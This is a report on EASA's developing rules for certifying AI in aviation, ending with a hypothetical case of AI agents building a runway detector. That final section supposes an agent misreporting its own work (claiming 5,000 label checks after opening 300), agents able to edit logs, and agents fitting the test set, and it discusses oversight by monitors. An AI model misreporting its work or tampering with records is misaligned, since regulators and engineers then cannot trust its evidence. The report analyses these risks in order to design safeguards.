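| Trace the data, control their quality and label them where necessary | DA-04, DM-02-SL, CM-01 |
| Keep the data sets independent | DM-06 |
| Verify performance and robustness | LM-09 to LM-13 |
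| Monitor the system in service and keep traceable records | EXP-05 to EXP-09 |

EASA would not allow a certified system to learn in service. A company could retrain its model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented change. The FAA makes the same distinction between AI that has already learned and AI that is still learning. EASA also keeps an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be.

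EASA's description is least specific about generalisation. EASA mentions uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs as problems, and expects companies to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they had verified a model's generalisation and robustness. EASA does not describe a method for this in either account, so an applicant with a large network still faces the problem that the MLEAP consortium could not solve. Monitoring in service would help to detect poor generalisation, but only once the aircraft was flying with the model.

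The ethics objectives changed more visibly. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, compares Issue 02's eight ethics objectives with the AI Act. EASA planned to keep at least three unchanged, including one on environmental impact. It moved overreliance on AI to human factors and some questions about interaction with AI to explainability. The slides mark none of the eight as dropped.

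### How pilots, companies and researchers responded

EASA opened the consultation for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (Halldale, 2026) still gave February as the expected closing month, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March. On September 10, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. Several interested groups have stated their views elsewhere.

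Pilots were the most critical. In their position paper *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them. ECA also told Halldale that rules should not appear to give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That conflicts with Level 2, at which a system may carry out actions under the user's oversight. ECA wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers black-box systems unsuitable.

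CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, described the framework more favourably. It expects authorities to ask for proof that companies trained their models on suitable, high-quality data from robust sources. CAE belonged to the group that helped to develop the proposal, along with Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the FAA, so its view is not independent.

At the November 2025 meeting, Spain was concerned about training inspectors to deal with AI, and Cyprus asked whether the rules would be out of date by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to work faster and was issuing special conditions for current technology. A special condition sets requirements for a design feature that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover.

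Researchers have concentrated on whether companies can produce the evidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes proving completeness as a significant engineering hurdle when an ODD has many parameters. The criticism concerns Issue 02 but applies equally to a rule that requires data to represent operating conditions. Adding two parameters to the landing system's eight, such as the sun's height and the wetness of the runway, would raise the number of cells from 390,625 to about 9.8 million.

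### The second proposal and the amended AI Act

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In September, Ryan said it was still to come.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Fields outside Article 108 benefit most from the delay, since EASA has warned that the Act could otherwise apply to them in full.

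The amendment also changes Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 108 takes effect through that regulation, so any extension to further fields would have to appear in it. In November 2025, EASA said it was working with the Commission on such an extension, for example to continuing airworthiness, which includes maintenance. With that extension, a company using AI to look for dents in fuselages could follow aviation rules instead of the full Act.

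### Proposed Issue 03

While the rulemaking continued, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on June 3 and invited comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, all of which NPA 2025-07 leaves out. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes these additions in more detail and is the source for the discussion below of how EASA treats ready-made models and safety benefits.

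### What replaces a data set in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to increase the total reward it can expect:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

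*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent of this kind. A neural network takes inputs including the bearings, distances and vertical separations of the aircraft in a sector, and gives each possible instruction a probability. The rewards encourage the agent to keep aircraft safely apart and avoid long detours. After training, the developers freeze the policy and run it on live traffic data in trials.

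The air traffic agent has no training data set labelled with correct instructions that could be inspected. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA instead wants evidence that the training scenarios are correct, complete and representative. For this agent, that would mean simulating enough kinds of traffic and weather, with aircraft that behave like real ones.

The reward also needs careful checking. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each extra mile flown and 100 points if two aircraft come too close. If a two-mile detour would remove a 1% risk of that, the agent learns to accept the risk, because it would lose 2 points by taking the detour and only 1 point on average by not taking it. The penalty for coming too close would have to exceed 200 points to change the agent's choice, or 200,000 points if the risk were one in 100,000. The penalty therefore acts as a safety requirement,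 and a mistake in it can affect every decision the agent learns to make.

An agent's own choices also determine what it experiences. If it learns early to keep aircraft far apart, it will meet few close encounters later in training. Millions of simulated hours could then contain very little practice at resolving them, so the applicant would need to count the situations that occurred as well as those it intended to include.

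Once the policy is frozen, testing may be easier than for a camera system, because a simulator can check automatically whether aircraft came too close and nobody has to label images. By the formula that Butler and Finelli used, about 460,000 independent scenarios without a failure would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per scenario in simulated traffic at 99% confidence. The MLEAP consortium's τ, the difference between test conditions and operation, would still have to be small enough for the result to hold in real traffic.

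### What symbolic AI would have to show

In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine combines facts and rules stored in a knowledge base to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down individually. EASA calls this logic- and knowledge-based AI and distinguishes it from ordinary rule-based software, in which programmers write every rule into the code.

The engine in a diversion adviser, for example, could combine three facts to reject the nearest airport: a sick passenger needs a hospital nearby, the airport's runway is too short when wet, and rain is due there in twenty minutes. EASA wants assurance that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and it treats this work as a counterpart to learning assurance.

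Process evidence is easier to produce for a rule-based system than for a neural network, because a reviewer can read each rule and trace it to a manual or an expert. But checking rules one at a time would not be enough, because two rules could each be right and still give dangerous advice together. A system that considers 40 yes-or-no facts could also face about 1.1 trillion combinations of them. Formal methods may help, since the rules are already written in logic.

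### Oversight when nobody is watching

At Level 3, an AI system decides and acts with little or no supervision. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and EASA proposes two ways to provide it. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI system in place of a person.

Remote oversight depends on the drone alerting its supervisor. If a drone gets into a dangerous situation once in 10,000 flights and detects it 99% of the time, the supervisor will receive no warning on one flight in a million. With one-hour flights, this rate would meet the limit for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one, even if the supervisor always responded correctly. The 99% figure may also be optimistic. On unfamiliar runways, Daedalean's partly trained network greatly underestimated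 its errors, and a system that does the same in flight may fail to alert the supervisor when it should.

With delegated oversight, no person has to respond in time, but the applicant must show that the independent system does not fail in the same situations as the system it oversees. If the independent system also contains a trained model, it needs learning assurance too.

### Ready-made models without training records

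A company that buys a large language model often cannot find out what data the supplier used. Issue 02 would then require the buyer to meet the training objectives itself, which it usually cannot do because it has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training.

Issue 03 covers large language models, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA would cautiously allow ready-made ones. Applicants would have to evaluate the models' performance carefully, and EASA would strictly limit how critical their use could be.

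Suppose an airline wants a language model to suggest likely causes when a mechanic describes a fault. The airline could write test questions, have experienced mechanics judge the answers, and then use the held-out formula to calculate how far the measured error might be from the true error. The formula doesn't require training records, but it is valid only if the test questions played no part in training.

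Missing records make that condition hard to check. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer to 5% of new questions, but 40% of the test questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its measured error will be 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. The airline could avoid this by settling on one version of the model before writing the test questions. It would also need the supplier to agree not to change the model without notice, since EASA expects companies to control every update.

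The operational design domain is also hard to define, because a mechanic can type almost anything. The airline might restrict the model to certain aircraft types and limit its answers to a list of known faults. That would make the tests more meaningful but remove much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

### Credit for a net safety benefit

Safety assessments normally concentrate on the harm a system could do by failing, and an applicant gets no credit for accidents the system would prevent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 would allow EASA to lower the required assurance level by one if an applicant showed that an AI system made operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a fixed minimum level, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

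Suppose a system warns pilots when another aircraft is on their runway. Without it, runway collisions would occur twice in every 100 million flights, and its warnings would prevent half of them. The system would also give a false warning once in 10,000 flights, and one false warning in 100,000 would lead to an accident because the crew braked hard or went around unnecessarily. The system would prevent ten accidents per billion flights and cause one.

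The conclusion depends heavily on how crews react to false warnings. If one false warning in 5,000 led to an accident, the system would cause 20 accidents per billion flights and do more harm than good. Service data could not quickly show whether the system helps, because it would take about a billion flights to prevent even ten accidents. The applicant would need to rely on simulations and less serious events, such as late braking.

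Issue 03 also allows for service experience from shadow operations, in which a system processes real data without influencing the flight. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce 300,000 hours of data annually. With no failures, that would support a failure rate below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 99% confidence, close to the limit for major failure conditions. The data would come from real operation, which answers part of the objection to simulated tests, but another instrument would be needed to detect the system's errors. Shadow operations also cannot show how pilots would respond to the system's warnings, because pilots do not receive them.

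### Whether EASA would accept less process evidence

The arrangement for ready-made models would accept performance tests in place of some training records, which are hardest to obtain for such models. The applicant would still have to define the permitted conditions and show how it built its test set, so the model would not be accepted as a black box. But a reviewer would know much less about unwanted behaviour that the tests did not trigger. This compromise is reasonable for a tool whose errors have minor effects, but much harder to defend where an error could significantly reduce safety margins.

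A net safety benefit would also relax the demand for evidence, by lowering the level that determines how much an applicant needs. In conventional software, moving from Level C to Level D removes 36 of the 62 objectives. Moving from B to C removes only seven, but could matter more for a trained model because EASA initially accepts supervised learning only up to Level C. Unless EASA rules this out, the lower level could bring some systems with hazardous failure conditions within that limit.

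The argument for the credit is that a demanding approval process can itself cause deaths by keeping a useful warning system out of cockpits. The objection is that an overall benefit does not show that the developers have found the system's errors. For example, the runway warning system might prevent ten accidents and cause one that better data would have avoided. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledged that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but insisted that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These statements are compatible if the expectation concerns the total risk to passengers, but they conflict if every component must meet the standard that its own possible failures would normally require.

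An applicant cannot yet rely on either concession, because RMT.0742 is based on Issue 02 and Issue 03 is still a draft. EASA would also need to say whether an applicant could combine the concessions by using a model with no training records and claiming a lower assurance level because the finished system prevents accidents.

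## A runway detector built by AI agents: could the evidence still be supplied?

Suppose a company has AI agents build a runway detector like Daedalean's. These agents are language models that can plan work, run programs and act on the results. They write the operational design domain (ODD), collect and label the images, design and train the network, test it, and write the file for EASA. A few engineers set the goal at the start and sign the application at the end. The safety assessment puts the detector at Level C, the highest level EASA will accept at first.

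The case is hypothetical, but companies already use AI for parts of this work. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, a system that helps engineers with certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a contest EASA held in September 2026. However, in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) noted that EASA and EUROCAE had concentrated on AI in service and that guidelines for using AI in certifiable development did not yet exist.

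### The existing rules for tools

Aviation has long had rules for software that helps produce other software. DO-330, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215, describes how to qualify these tools. It serves many fields, and each sets its own criteria for applying it, according to the toolmaker AdaCore. For airborne software, the Forum on Aeronautical Software (FAS) says a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process and nobody verifies its output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's aim that the tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

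There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems shows how the level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the assurance level of the airborne software:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its results to reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
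| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates code for the autopilot's flare rule could insert an error. A program that runs the tests could only miss one.

The agents that train the runway detector produce weights that will run on the aircraft, so the agents could insert errors. If nobody verified their output, they would need to be qualified at TQL-3. This would be very hard to achieve, because DO-330 asks for records of how the developers specified, designed and verified the tool itself. FAS explains that the developer of an off-the-shelf tool usually supplies part of this material and the user completes it. An AI company would therefore have to hand over records about a general-purpose model, which it might not have in the form DO-330 requires.

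According to FAS, the tools used to build or check a tool also need qualification at TQL-1 through TQL-4, unless someone verifies their output. For a language model, those tools would include the software that trained it.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that a company can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool's version, operating environment, requirements, records and qualification level all stay the same. If the tool changes, the applicant has to analyse the effects and repeat any work the change invalidates. If a supplier replaced its language model every four months, a two-year project would need five such analyses.

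TQL-5 is much less demanding. The user mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does it. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) confirms that the standard requires no separate qualification plan at this level. An agent that only checked other agents' labels might qualify at TQL-5.

### What EASA has said about AI-based tools

EASA handles AI-based tools separately from AI used in aircraft. Waller's slides show the tools as their own strand of work, alongside the rulemaking task and Issue 03 of the concept paper. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes no rules for such tools in its account of Issue 03's opening chapters. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, cites Issue 03 as relevant to AI tools. The slides also list ISO 22440, a draft international standard from outside aviation with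 an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

EASA stated its position most clearly in its September 2026 conference paper. It wants a risk-based filter to decide which tools need qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the DO-330 rule applied to AI.

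EASA's paper does not specify whether the verifier must be a person. 120magl's blog post *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the rules EASA proposed in 2025 exclude AI verification tools that lack independent human checks. If the final rules keep that exclusion, the company could not rely on a second group of agents alone to verify the first.

Other industries are considering similar limits. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that reviews safety requirements but cannot change them. The example classifies this tool as low-risk because other safeguards should catch its errors, but it does not allow anyone to use the assistant's review as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

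No regulator has published a ruling on a detector built entirely by agents, so applying these positions to one requires inference.

### What "fully and independently verified" could cover

The exemption would be easy to use for some of the agents' work. Daedalean's annotators took about 20 seconds to label each photograph, so people could relabel 200,000 photographs in about 1,100 hours and compare the results with the agents' labels. Engineers could also review and test the agents' conventional code under DO-178C.

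The exemption offers much less for the trained network. Nobody has a list of correct answers for every possible image, so engineers can't fully verify the network the way they verified the ACAS Xu networks against their tables. The company would still need learning assurance.

EASA's landing example claims very little credit for TensorFlow because later tests should reveal any serious fault. The company could not rely on the same reasoning if its agents chose the test images and decided which conditions mattered, which TensorFlow did not do. A mistake in the agents' understanding of the task could then affect the network and the tests in the same way, and the tests would not reveal it.

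Whether the company can replace the missing checks depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Examples from the detector's file | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Origin of the images, training settings, file versions, repeated training runs | The agents' account leaves out or misstates what they did |
| Repeatable results | Test scores, proofs, comparison of the trained and converted networks | The agents tried so many designs that one did well by luck, or they proved the wrong property |
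| Judgements | Whether the ODD is complete, why a design suits the task, whether a gap in the data matters | The explanation is convincing but wrong |

### Records that agents could keep

Agents could produce much better records than people usually do. Engineers rarely write down every setting they try, but a computer can save every command an agent runs and the version of each file it used. EASA's objectives also require the company to show that it can reproduce the training and that the result does not depend on a lucky starting point. Agents could repeat the training fifty times and record every run. They could also check all the labels, whereas Daedalean's inspectors checked a sample from each batch.

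*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of independent assurance for software written by agents, suggests what such a file could contain. The researchers released their prompts, the generated evidence, and the instructions given to the models that wrote two of the three services they used, along with those models' answers. They also released a protocol registered in advance and a log of departures from it. Such a protocol would be especially useful for the detector because it could fix the rule for choosing the winning design before the agents saw any results.

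The company would need to separate system logs from the agents' reports on their own work. Suppose an agent reports that it inspected 5,000 labels, but the storage system's log shows that it opened only 300 images. Without the log, the report would look like good evidence. The company can rely on the log to catch such errors only if the agents cannot edit it, so the storage and training systems should generate it.

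In *AI Considerations*, a set of slides from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, Ray (2026) suggests that companies using AI in design record the model's version and configuration, who ran it, when, and for what purpose. Ray also suggests recording when AI informs a decision and when a person reviews and approves its output.

The agents could also produce more records than an inspector can read. If they try a million designs and write one page about each, a person reading a page a minute would need about ten working years to read them all, so an inspector would have to sample. If one page in a thousand is false, a random sample of 500 pages has about a 61% chance of containing no false page. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a sample of about 4,600 pages.

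Stoppa and colleagues face the same problem with a database of aviation regulations they are building for use with AI. They expect that it would take people an extremely large effort to verify the whole database, so they are testing random checks. Each entry has space for its verification status, a reviewer's comments and the reviewer's name.

### Results that others can repeat

An outside laboratory can rerun a test without having to trust the agents. It can load the finished network, run it on the test images and compare the scores. It can also check that the converted network gives the same outputs as the trained one and runs within its time limit.

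Proofs are even easier to check, because a proof checker can confirm each step no matter who or what wrote it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its language model, Claude, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. At Level C, the company would need to qualify the proof checker only to TQL-5, which is far more realistic than qualifying the language model.

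Agents might prove that the detector's airborne code never reads outside its allotted memory, or that it performs exactly the arithmetic in the model description. Companies have generally reserved such proofs for small, critical programs because experts took so long to write them. If agents can write them quickly, a detector built by agents could have stronger evidence for its conventional code than most systems built by people.

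Each proof covers only the property someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's examples proves that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that run one task at a time and inputs up to a set size. The detector could process every image without a memory error and still mistake a river for a runway.

### What a large search does to a test score

Test scores are the most important repeatable result for the network itself, but automated development makes them harder to interpret. For 10,000 test images, the MLEAP consortium's held-out formula allows a gap of about 1.6 percentage points between the test score and expected performance, at 99% confidence. The formula assumes that the developers did not use those images to choose the network.

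Now suppose the agents prepare a million candidate networks and use the test set to choose the best. The limit must then hold for all of them at once, so the calculation must include the extra term ln M that the consortium used for training data, where M is now the number of candidates. Here ln M is about 13.8, which raises the limit to 3.1 percentage points. Testing a million candidates therefore only doubles the uncertainty, as long as the agents fixed all of them before seeing any test scores.

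Testing many networks is a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose a network makes a serious error on one image in 1,000. It has about one chance in 22,000 of making none on 10,000 test images, so a clean test of a single network would be good evidence that its error rate was lower. But if the agents tested a million networks like this and their errors were independent, about 45 would pass with a clean record. To keep the chance of any false pass at one in 22,000, the company would need a clean test on about 23,800 images, or 2.4 times as many.

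Agents would rarely fix every candidate in advance. They would look at the scores, change the design and try again, which is far riskier.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the detector only has to say whether an image contains a runway, and half of the 10,000 test images do. The agents create 1,000 detectors that guess at random. Each scores close to 50%, but by luck some score slightly higher and others slightly lower. The agents reverse the answers of those below 50% and let all 1,000 vote. The combined detector's expected score on the test set is approximately:

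Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) )

Here k is the number of detectors, n is the number of test images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is about 60%, but the combined detector will get only 50% of new images right, which is no better than chance. The measurement is off by 10 percentage points, whereas the limit on this error for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance is 2.5 points.

The formula for fixed candidates fails because the combined detector depends on the test results. Different results would have led the agents to reverse different detectors, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Allowing for all of them raises the limit to about 19 points.

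Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *The Reusable Holdout*. They generated data with random labels, so no method could beat 50% on new examples. Their program selected 500 variables that appeared useful on both the training data and the held-out data. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on the held-out data. They also proposed a safer way to reuse held-out data, which adds random noise to the answers and reveals as little as possible about the examples.

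An ordinary search would usually do less damage than these examples, because it would not combine thousands of guesses. But agents can run experiments day and night, and each time they keep a change because it improved the test score, they may fit the test set a little more closely.

### How a sealed test set helps

The best protection is to keep the test set away from the agents. An independent group could collect the images after the company has frozen the network, run the test and report only whether the network passed. If the network passes on its first attempt, the limit is 1.6 points again, however many designs the agents tried beforehand.

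Allowing a few more attempts would raise the limit only slightly. If the company stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been a fail, so ten attempts can lead to at most ten different networks, and the limit rises to about 1.9 points. This works only if the agents learn nothing else from the test. Seeing the images on which the network failed would help them improve it, but once they have seen them, the group should add those images to the development data and collect a new test set.

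The images also have to be independent. If each approach counts as one example, a test set of 200,000 images contains only about 370. The limit is then about 8.5 points for a single network and 16 points for a million candidates fixed in advance. An automated search makes each candidate cheaper, but the company still has to pay for the flights.

Full logs would help here, because the formula requires M. In a project run by people, nobody may know how many informal attempts preceded the final design. Agents' logs could give an exact count and show whether any agent opened the test images.

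### Judgements about what matters

Airports mark a closed runway with a large cross. Suppose the agents do not think of this and leave closed runways out of the ODD. The data requirements then omit them too, so the agents collect no images of closed runways and write no tests for them. Every link in the file is correct, but the detector may still guide a pilot towards a closed runway. A reviewer who only compares the documents with each other will find nothing wrong.

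People make such omissions too, which is why EASA expects specialists to review the ODD. Agents could help by reading accident reports and airport charts and proposing a thousand conditions that the ODD might lack. An experienced pilot would still have to decide which conditions matter, but could quickly reject the irrelevant ones. Recognising an important condition on a list is often easier than thinking of it unprompted.

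EASA asks the applicant to record, before training, why it chose a particular kind of model. If agents try 40,000 designs and pick the one with the best validation score, the score is the real reason. A language model could write another explanation afterwards, but that explanation would have played no part in the choice. It would be more honest for the applicant to justify the range of designs it allowed the agents to try and the rule for choosing among them. Reviewers could check both against the logs.

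*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives some evidence of how well language models make this sort of judgement. It gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had them choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

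These results don't show that agents would write a bad ODD, because research proposals are a different subject and, with only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points. But the newer models did no better, so the company should not assume that the agents' judgements will improve as their programming does. People reached only 77%, which suggests that one human reviewer may not be enough either.

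### Whether copies of one model can check each other

DO-178C requires independence for some objectives. The company could try to provide it by having one agent build the detector and another check it, but if both run on the same language model, they are likely to miss many of the same errors.

Suppose the builders leave 100 errors in the data and documents, and the first checker misses ten. A second, independent checker with the same 10% miss rate will leave about one. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses eight of the same ten, eight errors will remain. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail together, and copies of one model have much more in common than those programmers did.

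Comparing the checkers' findings would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose two checkers each find 40 errors and 36 of them are the same. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches by multiplying the catches and dividing by the overlap. The same method gives about 44 errors here:

40 × 40 / 36 ≈ 44

The checkers have found 44 different errors between them, which seem to be all the errors in the file if they searched independently, as the method assumes. But if the file contained 100 errors and neither copy could detect the same 56, the company would see the same figures.

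A better test is to plant known errors in the file. If a checker finds all 100 planted errors, we can say with 99% confidence that it misses fewer than about 4.5% of errors of that kind. The company should base at least some of the planted errors on mistakes that people found in the agents' earlier work, because invented errors may be easier to spot than those the agents make.

Teams of agents can also act less safely than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why this happens on software and consulting tasks, and found that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group discussion and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

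The successful measures resemble ordinary aviation practice, in which a plan assigns each check to someone. They might make a team of agents more diligent, but would not help if all the agents tend to miss the same kinds of problems.

For stronger independence, the company could use a model from another supplier and give it the requirements and the raw data without the builders' explanations. Suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, so the two models may still miss the same errors. The FAA's administrator has named certification projects as a possible use of AI. If the FAA reviewed the file using the model that wrote it, the agency might miss the same errors as the company.

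### Who signs

A person or a company still has to take responsibility for the application. The FAA already holds companies responsible for their evidence, no matter how they produced it. Ray also wants formal, independent verification by qualified people and a clear chain of decisions that leads back to a person. She warns that "The tool suggested it" can become an excuse.

A signature is good evidence only if the signer has checked the contents. An engineer with two 40-hour weeks to approve a 20,000-page file would have about 14 seconds per page. Ray recommends requiring both human approval and an independent model check, because people tend to trust AI output too much. That seems reasonable for routine documents, but engineers would need to do much of the thinking themselves for the ODD, the safety requirements and the decision to accept a gap in the data.

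### A complete file that no person understands

Suppose the agents finish the file, with an entry for each of EASA's 48 learning assurance objectives. The logs are accurate, an outside laboratory has repeated the tests, and the network has passed a sealed test on the first attempt. But nobody at the company can explain how the detector works or why the agents built it as they did.

Most of the objectives require the applicant to define, record or verify something, and the file could satisfy their wording, but some would be harder to meet. EASA expects specialists to review the requirements and the ODD, and skimming them would not count as a review. Its explainability objectives also require useful information for engineers, regulators and investigators, and an explanation that none of them understands would not qualify. Even on a literal reading, the file would probably be incomplete.

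The guidance aims for justified confidence in the detector, which is harder to achieve. The company could be fairly confident in the detector's average performance under the conditions in the sealed test, but it would have much less reason to believe the agents had thought of the right conditions. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its type. A million more training records would not make up for the lack of an informed review of the ODD.

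Understanding also matters after approval. Suppose that two years later the detector identifies a taxiway as a runway at dusk. The logs might let investigators find every similar training image within an hour, which would be an improvement on most projects. They would then have to decide whether other airports were at risk and whether the fleet should stop using the system. If the supplier had withdrawn the language model by then, the investigators could not question the agents that built the detector. A newer model could offer an explanation, but it would have to infer the reasons from the same records the investigators had.

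In a conventional airliner project, as the company could point out, no single person understands the whole file either, but someone understands each part and can answer questions about it. A regulator could test whether this holds for the detector by picking twenty decisions at random and asking the company's engineers to explain them without help from the agents. It could also ask the engineers to predict the effect of changing one of the decisions, then check the prediction by retraining the network.

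How much this should matter depends on why process evidence works, and Graydon and Holloway found that little is known about how much the existing standards contribute to safety. The records may help because people have to think to produce them. An engineer who traces the flare requirement to its code has to read both, and may notice that 50 feet is the wrong height. If this is why they help, a file written by agents is weaker evidence than an identical file written by people. But if records help mainly because they let others find mistakes, the agents' fuller records could be stronger evidence.

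Companies could study this with low-risk functions at Level D. They could have people develop some components and agents develop others, plant the same kinds of errors in both sets of projects, and count how many remain in the finished components.
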